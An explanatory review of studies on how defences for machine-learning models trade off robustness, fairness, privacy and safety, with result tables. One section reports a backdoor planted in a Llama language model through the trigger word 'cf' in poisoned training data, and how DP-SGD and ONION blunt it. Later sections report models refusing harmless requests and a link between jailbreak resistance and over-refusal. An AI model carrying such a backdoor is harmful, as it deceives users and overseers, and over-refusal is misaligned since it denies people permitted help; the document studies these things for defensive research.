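With public pretraining, Bu and Zhang report 69% robust accuracy against alterations of 4 steps at ε = 2, which is 16 points above a non-private model. The learning-rate test suggests that such a lead depends heavily on how carefully the non-private model is tuned for robustness, since the lead in that test was only 1.4 points after tuning. That test also used a gradient-based attack, which gradient masking can defeat, so an attack that relies only on the model's decisions would be a useful check. Song and colleagues used alterations twice as large on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training remains the better-tested defence against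 alterations larger than 4 steps.

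## Experiments on robustness and fairness

Adversarial training helps some kinds of input much more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with ordinary training and once with Mądry and colleagues' method against alterations of up to 8 brightness steps. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so no class had less data than another. The table shows the two easiest and the two hardest classes.

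| Class | Ordinary accuracy after ordinary training | Ordinary accuracy after adversarial training | Accuracy under attack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

Adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between cars and cats on unaltered images from 10 points to 29. The attack fooled the ordinary network on every image, so adversarial training improved accuracy under attack for every class, but it raised accuracy on cars almost four times as much as on cats. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network, with photographs of house numbers and with a certified defence.

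A network that recognises some classes of objects worse than others is not unfair to anyone, because those classes are not groups of people. Uneven protection can still be dangerous, for example if a car's vision system resists tampering with most road signs but not with one type. Researchers need to test separately whether adversarial training also widens gaps between groups of people.

### How far newer methods close the gap between classes

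Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fair-Robust-Learning, starts from an adversarially trained network and repeats three steps.

1. Measure each class's errors on 300 images per class that the network does not train on.
2. If a class's ordinary error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, such as 5 points, give that class more weight in training.
3. If the attack flips too many of a class's correct answers, train that class against larger alterations, up to 16 steps.

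| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Average, unaltered | Worst class, unaltered | Average, under attack | Worst class, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| Fair-Robust-Learning | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

The third step matters because extra weight alone did not make a class more robust overall. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to resisting attacks on deer images, attacks turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones, but the network made more mistakes on unaltered deer images.

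Later methods have gained only a little more. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares many of them under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The paper's own method, ABSLD, trains a small network to imitate a larger robust one. The larger network supplies labels such as "80% cat, 15% dog", and ABSLD makes these labels more definite for classes that are hard for the small network and vaguer for easy ones. WAT, from 2023, trains directly for the worst class. The table gives accuracy under attack. For CIFAR-100, "worst" means the worst 10 of its 100 classes.

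| Method | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst class | CIFAR-100 average | CIFAR-100 worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.4% | 16.8% | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| Fair-Robust-Learning | 46.5% | 28.1% | 21.1% | 2.8% |
| WAT | 46.0% | 29.5% | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| ABSLD | 50.3% | 31.0% | 25.4% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the three remedies cut the gap between the average and the worst class from 30 points to between 16 and 19, with almost no drop in the average. ABSLD's 1.5-point lead over WAT on the worst class is weak evidence that it is better, because each class has only 1,000 test images, which gives a worst-class figure a standard error of about 1.4 points. On CIFAR-100, ABSLD raised the average and the worst classes by similar amounts, so the gap stayed at about 20 points. WAT narrowed it to 14, mostly by lowering the average.

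Whether more robust models are less fair to some classes depends on how inequality is measured. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 publicly available robust CIFAR-10 models and scored each class using a certified lower limit on how much an image must be altered to change the model's answer. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four, so the difficulty probably lies more in the images than in any one training method. The paper also found larger gaps between the best and worst classes in the more robust models, and concluded that robustness and fairness are in tension.

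By their own figures, the worst class was better protected in the most robust models, even though it was further behind the best class in absolute terms. It scored between 0.22 and 0.34 in the five models with the highest overall scores, and below 0.10 in the eight with the lowest. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, was also lower in the top five (0.11 to 0.14) than in any other model (0.18 to 0.33).

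### Why equal errors can bring the boundary closer

A fairness constraint can also weaken robustness. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) attribute this to the distance between examples and the model's decision boundary. They analyse two classes that differ in one measurement, with one class more spread out than the other. Xu and colleagues analysed nearly the same setting to explain the gap between cats and cars.

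Suppose a machine sorts equal numbers of plums and apples by diameter, calling anything above a cut-off an apple. Plums average 5 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and apples average 8 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm. An attacker can alter each measurement by up to 0.5 cm. Tran and colleagues' formulas give three different best cut-offs, depending on the goal.

| | Fewest errors | Equal errors | Fewest errors under attack |
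|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 6.42 cm | 6.00 cm | 6.74 cm |
| Plums missorted | 7.8% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Apples missorted | 21.5% | 15.9% | 26.4% |
| Plums missorted under attack | 17.9% | 30.9% | 10.8% |
| Apples missorted under attack | 29.4% | 22.7% | 35.2% |
| Average missorted under attack | 23.7% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

The loss of robustness comes about as follows.

1. Apples vary more than plums, so at the most accurate cut-off the machine missorts many more apples.
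2. To equalise the errors, it has to lower the cut-off to 6.00 cm, which turns some missorted apples into correct ones and some correct plums into missorted ones.
3. The new cut-off is only 1 cm from the average plum, where plums are densely packed. An alteration of 0.5 cm now flips 15% of all plums from right to wrong, compared with 10% before.
4. Fewer apples flip than before, but the change is small because apples are thinly spread around the cut-off. The average error therefore rises by 1.2 points without an attack and by 3.1 points with one.

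The machine missorts plums and apples at equal rates on unaltered measurements, but under attack it missorts 31% of plums and 23% of apples. A fairness test that used only unaltered measurements would miss this difference.

Adversarial training moves the cut-off the other way, to 6.74 cm. Like clipping in Bu and Zhang's example, this protects the tightly packed class at the expense of the spread-out one, and the gap in ordinary errors grows from 14 to 22 points. If apples varied as little as plums, all three cut-offs would be 6.50 cm and there would be no conflict. The conflict here comes from one class being harder to classify than the other, and a second measurement that separated the fruits better, such as colour, could reduce it.

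Tran and colleagues proved that, for small alterations and moderate differences in spread, the cut-off that equalises errors gives a shorter average distance to the boundary than any other cut-off between the two averages. The proof treats each class as a group, so the only way to equalise errors is to move one shared boundary.

### Measured losses of robustness

Tran and colleagues tested the explanation on neural networks in four tasks. In two, a network predicted a person's ethnicity (five categories) or age (nine bands) from photographs in UTKFace, though they noted that predicting such traits from faces is ethically flawed. The other two used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They treated the classes as the groups in all four tasks. They tried two fairness methods with several network designs and ran each setting ten times. One method penalizes differences between each group's loss and the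 overall loss, and the other puts extra emphasis on the groups with the highest loss.

With both methods, stronger fairness settings narrowed the differences between groups and brought test images closer to the boundary. The fair networks also made more ordinary errors, so they were bound to lose some accuracy under attack. To separate these errors from those caused by the attack, Tran and colleagues counted only the images that a network classified correctly until the attacker altered them. For ethnicity, the fair networks had up to 9% more of these errors than the ordinary one, which is a modest loss.

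Much of the conflict between fairness and robustness depends on the loss used in training. The usual loss has no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified examples can dominate a group's loss, and the fairness penalty then moves the decision boundary a long way to reduce it. Tran and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the ramp loss, which counts any mistake as at most 1. An example 10 units on the wrong side of the boundary adds about 10 to the usual loss but only 1 to the ramp loss. In most of their tests, networks trained with the ramp loss were both fairer and more robust than networks trained with the same fairness method and the usual loss.

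### Tests on groups of people

Networks can be easier to fool for some groups of people than for others, even without adversarial training or a fairness constraint. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, estimated how far each image was from the decision boundary in commonly used networks, including ones trained on two collections of face photographs. In almost every case, some subgroups were less robust than others, sometimes along lines of race or gender. For example, an alteration changed the predicted age group of a Black woman, while an equally large one left the prediction for a white man unchanged. Such differences can exist even when accuracy is equal. Nanda and colleagues drew two classifiers that were both right about every example, but in one of them a small alteration could flip the predictions for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other.

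The effect of adversarial training on groups of people is less clear than its effect on classes. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) cite a 2021 study by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training worsened equalised odds on Adult, the older census income data. In their own experiment on Adult, which compared men and women, the attacker could change six numeric fields, such as age and hours worked, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives results for a small neural network, averaged over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people who earn more than $50,000 and the accuracy for everyone else. A positive gap means the model favoured men.

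| Training | Balanced accuracy, unaltered | Balanced accuracy, under attack | Gap in positive decisions, unaltered | Gap in positive decisions, under attack | Equal opportunity gap, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| Adversarial, with a fairness limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 |

The attack widened the gap in positive decisions by 5.6 points for the ordinary model. Adversarial training prevented nearly all of that widening but did not reduce the existing gap. For logistic regression, a simpler model, adversarial training also raised the equal opportunity gap from 12 to 17 points, although that gap varied by 4 to 5 points between runs.

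The fairness limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores nearly halved the gap in positive decisions. It lowered balanced accuracy by about 3 points both with and without an attack, and the share of correct decisions that the attacker could flip fell slightly, from 3.3% to 3.0%. The limit therefore seems to have reduced accuracy without the separate loss of robustness that Tran and colleagues measured. One possible reason is that the model does not predict sex in Adult, so a fairness limit need not push one boundary towards one group. Rivas and Frank did not train a model with the fairness limit alone, so their results don't show its effect without adversarial training.

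The limit shifted part of the unfairness from the gap in positive decisions to the equal opportunity gap. The share of high earners whom the model correctly identified fell by 11 points among men and rose by 6 among women, which reversed the equal opportunity gap. With the tightest limit, the gap in positive decisions under attack fell to 2.9 points, but the equal opportunity gap reached 22.5 points in women's favour. For logistic regression, the tightest limit also lowered balanced accuracy under attack to 59%, below the 64% of a model with no defence.

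Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) made a broader comparison in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*. They applied 12 fairness methods to Adult, Compas and a set of German credit records, and estimated which changes in accuracy, fairness and robustness caused others. The pattern of conflicts again changed with the fairness measure. They call the conflict between fairness and robustness inevitable, but three datasets can show only that it is common.

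### When robustness and fairness improve together

Training a model to ignore changes in group identity can improve both robustness and fairness. Suppose a comment filter rates "I am a gay man" as more toxic than "I am a tall man". Training the filter to give the same score when someone swaps the identity word makes it robust to that swap and removes a direct source of unequal treatment. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023), a catalogue of conflicts between ethical principles, cites studies in which such training improved fairness both between individuals and between groups. The benefit is limited to the words developers think to swap, and a filter may still misjudge a dialect it rarely saw in training.

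Protecting the worst-off group also makes a model robust to one kind of distribution shift, a change in the mix of groups. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of group A and 25% of group B. If 90% of people belong to group A, the overall error is 7%, but it rises to 15% if the model moves to a region where the groups are equally common. A model that is wrong about 12% of each group does worse in the first region, but its overall error is 12% for any mix of the groups. This holds only if the model's error within each group stays the same after the move. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a model by minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average loss.

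Adversarial alterations to training data can help or harm under-represented groups when the data distribution shifts. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) examines models that can rely on a misleading cue. For example, a bird classifier may learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them and so fail on the few photographed on land. Wang and colleagues trained one classifier, altered the training data to mislead it, and trained a second classifier on the altered data.

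The result can go either way, as two examples show. Suppose the bird's shape gives a signal of 2 towards the correct answer, while the background gives a signal of 1 that points the right way in 75% of photographs, for an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An alteration that moves every signal by 0.5 towards the wrong answer reduces the shape's signal to 1.5 and the background's average to 0, so the second classifier gains little by using the background. Now suppose the shape gives a signal of only 1, while the background gives 4 and is right 95% of the time. The same alteration lowers the shape's signal from 1 to 0.5 but the background's average only from 3.6 to 3.1. The background becomes relatively more useful, and the classifier does worse on the rare birds on land.

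Wang and colleagues' theory and synthetic-data tests agree with this pattern. When the misleading cue was moderately common, alterations that could move every feature by the same amount reduced reliance on it across a wide range of conditions. When the cue was almost always present, they helped only if the true feature was easier to learn. A developer who wants adversarial training to help a rare group therefore has to check how strongly the label correlates with a misleading cue in the training data, and measure accuracy for that group directly.

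## Studies that test many defences and risks together

The experiments described so far each apply one defence and measure one or two side effects, but a developer who must protect a model against several risks needs to know how each defence affects every risk. Duddu and colleagues gathered the published evidence on how seven defences affect eight risks, 56 pairs in all. They found evidence, or a close analogy, for 42 pairs, including those where the defence targets the risk itself. Nobody had studied the other 14.

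The table shows the direction of the effect that five of the defences have on six of the risks. Outlier removal deletes unusual training records, because poisoned ones often stand out. Explanations show the user how much each input feature contributed to a decision. In attribute inference, an attacker uses a model's output to guess a sensitive fact about a person, such as their race. In distribution inference, the attacker guesses a property of the whole training set, such as the share of women. "Mixed" means that results conflict.

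| Defence | Altered inputs | Poisoned data | Membership inference | Attribute inference | Distribution inference | Unequal treatment of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | lower (intended) | mixed | higher | not studied | higher | higher |
| Outlier removal | lower | lower (intended) | higher | higher | not studied | higher |
| Differential privacy | mixed | mixed | lower (intended) | lower | mixed | higher |
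| Group fairness constraint | higher | higher | higher | mixed | lower | lower (intended) |
| Explanations | higher | higher | higher | higher | not studied | mixed |

Every defence in the table except differential privacy makes membership inference easier. Removing outliers deletes the records that are easiest for an attacker to identify, but the retrained model then memorises the next most unusual records, which exposes those people instead. The deleted records may also come from a minority group, which then has even less data.

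Most of these results come from separate studies with different data, networks and attacks, and some pairs were tested in only one study. The table therefore shows the likely direction of a side effect but not its size.

### The memorisation conjecture

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie these side effects. Overfitting is the gap between training and test accuracy. Memorisation is measured for a single record, as the chance that the model labels it correctly after training on it, minus the chance after training without it. Suppose networks trained on a patient's scan diagnose it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 30% of the time. The memorisation score for that scan is 65 percentage points. A model can memorise a few unusual records and still be as accurate on new data as on its training data, so one measure cannot replace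 the other.

They list eight factors that affect overfitting and memorisation, such as the size of the training set, the number of rare cases in it, the size of the model and the distance between training records and the decision boundary. They then predict a side effect as follows.

1. Find the factors that matter both to the defence and to the risk.
2. If the defence and the risk both go up with a factor, or both go down with it, predict that the defence raises the risk. If they move in opposite directions, predict that it lowers the risk.
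3. If the factors disagree, follow the one that the attack depends on most, which takes expert judgement.
4. Test the prediction.

The method's predictions depend heavily on the judgement in step 3. The survey lists six factors that adversarial training and membership inference share. Four of them point to less leakage and two to more, and experiments found more. The method predicts this correctly only by giving priority to one factor, how differently the model behaves on members and non-members. That choice is reasonable because membership attacks exploit this difference, but it also makes it possible to fit the method to known results. The method also does not cover the effect of adversarial training or differential privacy on fairness between groups, because rare records need not belong to a minority.

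Predictions about unstudied pairs of defence and risk are a better test, and Duddu and colleagues tested two. The first was that a fairness constraint makes it harder to reconstruct people's data from a model's outputs, because it makes the outputs for different groups more alike. They trained a network on 15,470 US census records with ten features each, and penalised it whenever a second network could guess race or sex from its output. An attacker then tried to recover the ten features from the output alone.

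| | Ordinary network | With fairness constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| Positive-decision rate of one racial group as a share of the other's | 47% | 94% |
| The same for sex | 30% | 91% |
| Attacker's reconstruction error | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The attacker's error rose, as predicted. With 20 or 30 features, the error was about the same for both networks, which also fits the conjecture because more features make reconstruction hard for either network. But the fair network was 6 points less accurate, and the experiment did not include an equally inaccurate ordinary network as a control. Some of the protection may therefore come from the fair network's outputs carrying less information.

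The other prediction was that explanations reveal properties of the training set. The attacker saw only the explanations and had to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training records. With one type of explanation, the attacker was right 81% of the time when the model used 15 features, 66% with 25 and 50% with 35, which is no better than guessing. The attack also worked better on larger networks of the same accuracy. These results show that explanations leak information, but not that publishing them adds to the leak, because the study compared the attacker with random guessing and not with an attacker who sees the model's ordinary predictions.

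### Amulet and a planted trigger

Comparing many pairs of defences and risks fairly requires the same data, models and attacks throughout. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for this purpose. The library contains attacks for seven risks, from altered inputs to distribution inference, and metrics for unfairness between groups. Its defences include adversarial training, outlier removal, DP-SGD and a fairness method like the one in the census experiment. For membership inference, it uses Carlini and colleagues' strong attack and reports the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. It has no defence against attribute or distribution inference.

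With Amulet, Waheed and colleagues filled two of the 14 gaps in the survey. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on attribute inference, and outlier removal did not change how closely an attacker could copy a model. Duddu and colleagues had not predicted whether adversarial training would raise or lower the risk of attribute inference. Although the two factors that this defence and risk share both suggested a lower risk, they expected another factor, how much the model's outputs differ between groups, to matter more. They did not know whether adversarial training would increase or reduce that difference.

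Their most informative test used Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, which they trained on 67,349 examples to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An attacker had inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the examples and given them all the same label. A model that learns this association has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. The table shows the share of test sentences containing the trigger that received the attacker's label, averaged over five runs.

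| Poisoned examples | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD, which is designed to protect privacy, also almost eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 examples. It did not help against one planted with 3,367 examples, 5% of the data. Testing only one of these amounts would have suggested either that private training stops backdoors or that it does nothing against them. DP-SGD also lowered accuracy on clean sentences from about 96% to 94% at ε = 8 and to between 88% and 90% at ε = 1.

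Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that the guarantee weakens from ε for one record to kε for k records. This explains the direction of the result but not the strong protection at 67 examples. With that many examples, even at ε = 1, the guarantee allows the attack's chance of success to grow by a factor of e^67, or about 10^29, so it sets no effective limit. The protection must come from how clipping and noise happen to affect a few unusual gradients, and an attacker who designed the examples with DP-SGD in mind might get past it.

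ONION, a defence made for this attack that deletes words that look out of place in a sentence, did better. It kept the attack's success rate at about 8% at every poisoning rate and lowered accuracy by roughly two points. However, the trigger "cf" was easy to spot because it is not a word, and a trigger made of ordinary words would be harder to spot.

### Side effects of defences in language models

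Developers of language models use other defences, mostly retraining a finished model so that it declines harmful requests, avoids stereotypes or forgets private information. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested how such defences affect the risks they do not target. Their method, CrossRiskEval, gives a model nine scores before and after a defence is applied, and a higher score always means more risk.

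| Area | Score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | How toxic the replies are |
| Safety | Misuse | Share of harmful instructions the model does not refuse |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Share of harmless requests it refuses |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Errors in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Share of stereotypes it agrees with |
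| Fairness | Bias query | Share of prejudiced questions it does not refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | How far its judgements about privacy differ from people's |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Share of direct requests for private data it does not refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | How often it completes a real person's email address |

The study covered 32 defended models. Meng and colleagues created 18 of them under controlled conditions by applying six defences, two each for safety, fairness and privacy, separately to three small models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B). Other researchers had released the remaining 14. For each defended model, Meng and colleagues compared the six scores outside the defence's own area with those of the undefended version. They excluded 26 comparisons in which the risk was close to zero both before and after the defence, leaving 166.

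Of these 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change, which was harmful in 83 and helpful in 45. Of the 32 models, 29 became significantly worse on at least one risk that the defence did not target.

Chance cannot explain so many changes, since 166 tests at a 5% threshold would produce about eight false positives. But a significant change may still be tiny. One privacy defence raised the 8B Llama model's bias recognition errors from 59.0% to 59.9%, which counts as a harm. Other changes were large. With one safety defence, Gemma did not refuse 31.2% of direct requests for private data, up from 2.4% without it. The significance test compares five runs of the same two models with different random word choices, so it can show that the two models differ, but not that applying the defence again would have the same effect.

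Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by 41 to 8 among the released models, but only by 42 to 37 among the controlled ones. Part of this difference may come from a general loss of ability in the released models. Meng and colleagues found that the controlled models' scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 2.4 points, but they report no such check for the released models. The nearly even split in the controlled group is therefore the better estimate of what a careful developer should expect.

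The same defence could also help one model and harm another. DPO, which trains a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, moved the 1B Llama model's judgements about privacy 28% further from people's, but moved those of the other two models 9% and 3% closer. Two privacy defences had opposite effects on the 1B Llama model's misuse score, which NPO raised by 35% and RMU lowered by 8%, so a developer cannot predict a defence's side effects from its purpose.

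### Fairness defences harm privacy more than the reverse

One pattern did hold across the controlled models. The table counts the significant changes for each combination of target and side effect.

| Defence aimed at | Risk measured | Harmful changes | Helpful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Privacy | 14 | 2 |
| Fairness | Safety | 8 | 6 |
| Privacy | Fairness | 5 | 6 |
| Privacy | Safety | 6 | 6 |
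| Safety | Fairness | 2 | 8 |
| Safety | Privacy | 7 | 9 |

Fairness defences harmed privacy in 14 of 17 comparisons, while privacy defences harmed fairness about as often as they helped it. The controlled models used only two fairness defences, so the asymmetry could be specific to those two. That is less likely because four of the released models had other kinds of fairness defences, and all 12 of their privacy risk scores rose, although two rose from zero. The largest increase was in a 7B Llama 2 model whose developers had edited the parts that carry gender stereotypes. After the edit, the share of direct requests for private data that it failed to refuse rose from 43% to 98%.

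Meng and colleagues do not establish why the asymmetry exists. The asymmetry fits a pattern from classifiers, where fairness constraints increased membership leakage, but the cause is probably different. The classifiers memorised the records of small groups, whereas the edited Llama model became more likely to answer.

### Harms that only stronger tests reveal

Simple tests missed some side effects. A 7B Mistral model refused every direct request for private data both before and after Safe Unlearning, a defence that removes harmful knowledge. Meng and colleagues then ran an extraction attack, giving the model a few real names with their email addresses from a public archive of the company Enron and asking it to complete another. The leakage score rose from 34% to 54% after the defence. The model also refused every prejudiced question, but the share of stereotypes it agreed with rose from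 19% to 49%.

The 1B Llama model showed the same mismatch after Safe Unlearning. The success rate of direct requests fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, while leakage rose from 20.0% to 22.6%. A company that checked only direct requests would have approved both this model and the Mistral model. The Mistral result is much stronger evidence, because the Llama model's leakage score varied by 4 to 5 points between runs.

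### Whether any retraining would do the same

Any further training can disturb a language model, so a harmful change after a defence may have nothing to do with the defence's purpose. To test this, Meng and colleagues took four cases where a defence had increased a risk and trained the same base models on school maths problems instead, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

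| Model and defence | Risk that rose | Change with the defence | Change with maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, privacy defence (NPO) | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama 1B, fairness defence (Unbias) | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama 8B, fairness defence (Unbias) | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma 2B, fairness defence (Task Vector) | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

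In two cases, maths training lowered the risk, so the defence itself must have raised it. In the other two, maths training produced about a third of the rise. These four are among the larger harms in the study, and smaller ones may well be ordinary effects of retraining.

### Freezing the neurons that two risks share

Meng and colleagues also looked for a mechanism inside the models. They used three steps to search for neurons that affect two risks in opposite directions. A neuron is a small unit in a network whose activation rises or falls with the input.

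1. For each of the two risks, find the neurons that most affect the probability of a telltale word, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request.
2. Take the neurons that appear in both lists, push each one's activation up and down, and keep those that lower one risk while raising the other.
3. In the defended model, reset these neurons to the activations they had before the defence, and see whether the added risk goes away.

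Across five conflicts, the reset removed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the rise in the telltale word's probability. Resetting the same number of random neurons removed at most 3.5%. Because the researchers changed the neurons directly, this is stronger evidence of a cause than the correlations behind the memorisation conjecture, but they measured only the probability of one word, not the model's full behaviour.

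They then used the finding to prevent the harm with Conflict-Aware Freezing, which keeps the weights of these neurons fixed while the defence trains the rest of the model. The table gives the risk scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and defence | Risk that rose | Neurons frozen | Before the defence | After the defence | With freezing | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
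| Llama 1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 52 | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama 1B, NPO | Misuse | 83 | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama 8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 82 | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 79% |
| Gemma 2B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 165 | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |
| Llama 8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 82 | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |

Freezing reduced the added risk every time, and each model still met the target for its original defence. The 35% and 63% reductions are the most informative because they apply to the two largest increases in risk. The 100% reduction applies to an increase of less than one point. In the 196% case, the model ended up with a lower risk than before any defence, either because freezing also reduced the original risk or because the score varies between training runs.

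The method is limited in practice because a developer must know in advance which side effect to prevent, and then find the neurons for that pair of risks. Meng and colleagues report only how freezing affected the target risk, the one harmed risk and general knowledge, so it could have worsened another of the nine scores.

### Fine-tuning for privacy awareness

CrossRiskEval found that improving privacy had mixed effects on fairness, but an earlier study, *The Tug of War Within* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024), found a clear conflict. It tested four language models of about seven billion parameters for fairness awareness and privacy awareness, the shares of sensitive requests in each area that a model handles properly, for example by declining to give out a social security number. Fine-tuning the models on a few thousand examples to improve privacy awareness reduced their fairness awareness.

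They blame neurons that serve both purposes, and their remedy, SPIN, switches those neurons off without any training.

1. Score each weight in the network by how much the model's loss on fairness examples would change if the weight were zero, which they estimate by multiplying the weight by its gradient. Do the same with privacy examples.
2. Select the weights that score highest on both.
3. Remove from the selection any weights that matter for general ability.
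4. Set the rest to zero.

The table compares the original models with SPIN and with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

| Model | Fairness awareness: original | Fine-tuned | SPIN | Privacy awareness: original | Fine-tuned | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 66.8% | 54.2% | 75.0% | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 55.7% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 77.9% | 71.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 55.0% | 40.5% | 57.8% | 37.6% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
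| Llama 2 7B | 73.9% | 54.8% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 67.6% | 84.3% |

SPIN improved both measures on all four models, although fine-tuning improved privacy more than SPIN did on Mistral and Vicuna. SPIN needs only a few hundred examples. It works even with examples of bad behaviour, because it uses them to locate neurons rather than to train the model.

The fine-tuning results only partly support the idea of a trade-off. Qian and colleagues tried four fine-tuning methods on each model, and fairness awareness fell in all 16 cases. Privacy awareness rose in ten cases and fell in the other six, including all four on Llama 2. In those six cases fine-tuning reduced both properties rather than trading one for the other.

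Their theorem also does not explain why the fairness and privacy scores both went up. They prove that removing information common to two internal representations lowers the mutual information between them, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. They confirm that mutual information fell in all four models. But separating fairness from privacy does not by itself make a model better at either.

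CrossRiskEval and SPIN both trace conflicts to shared neurons, but one preserves those neurons and the other deletes them. For privacy, Qian and colleagues trained the models to give new answers, while the privacy defences in the controlled part of CrossRiskEval made models forget. Whether a privacy defence harms fairness in a language model therefore seems to depend on the method, as it did for classifiers.

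### Comparing finished models

A much larger study, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), compared language models as their developers had released them. It gave 121 models 46 tests, all in English, and combined the results into nine scores from 0 to 100. Five of the scores cover privacy, fairness, refusal of harmful requests, resistance to altered inputs, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The newest commercial models tested date from late 2025.

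They then calculated how the scores correlate across models. A correlation of 1 means two scores always rise together, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

- Privacy was nearly unrelated to the other scores. Its average correlation with them, ignoring the sign, was 0.13, and six of the eight correlations were not statistically significant. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests, at 0.38.
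- Models that resisted jailbreaks better also refused more harmless requests (a correlation of −0.39 between resistance and willingness to answer).
- Resistance to deliberately altered text and to changes of style, such as rewriting a sentence in Shakespearean English, went together, at 0.75.

GPT-4o had the highest privacy score of any model, 91.1, but scored only 51.4 for jailbreak resistance. Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5 for jailbreak resistance and 48.4 for privacy, so a buyer could not have inferred either model's score on one measure from its score on the other.

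Privacy defences may have side effects despite the near-zero correlation. Suppose three developers clean their training data with different degrees of care, and their models score 60, 70 and 80 on both privacy and fairness. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. If each developer then added a defence that raised privacy by 5 points and lowered fairness by 5, the privacy scores would be 65, 75 and 85, and the fairness scores would be 55, 65 and 75. The correlation would still be perfect, although the defence had reduced fairness in every model. Detecting this effect requires comparing the same model with and without the defence.

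Other features of the data make causes hard to identify.

- The privacy score is an average of four tests. Some measure whether the model refuses to give out personal data and others whether it has memorised any. CrossRiskEval found that these can move in opposite directions, so the average may hide both changes.
- Models from one family are alike. Five Qwen3.5 models all scored between 98 and 100 on jailbreak resistance and between 48 and 55 on privacy. The 121 models therefore contain fewer than 121 independent pieces of evidence.
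- Deniz and colleagues left the providers' content filters switched on, so a commercial model's score may partly reflect a filter outside the model.

Deniz and colleagues report that privacy fell in five of seven model families from one generation to the next, with the largest drop, 21.7 points, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But the model they label GPT-5 is GPT-5 mini, a smaller version, so some of that drop may be due to the model's size rather than its generation.

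The closest they come to an experiment is a comparison of models built from the same base. Developers had trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. The score for resistance to altered text fell from 56.9 to 2.6, while privacy fell only from 78.6 to 73.5 and fairness from 65.7 to 59.3. They attribute the collapse to distillation making the model overconfident and therefore fragile. But random guessing would score far above 2.6, because many of the test questions have only two or three possible answers. A simpler explanation is that the distilled model may often have failed to give a usable answer, for instance because its reasoning ran past the limit on reply length.

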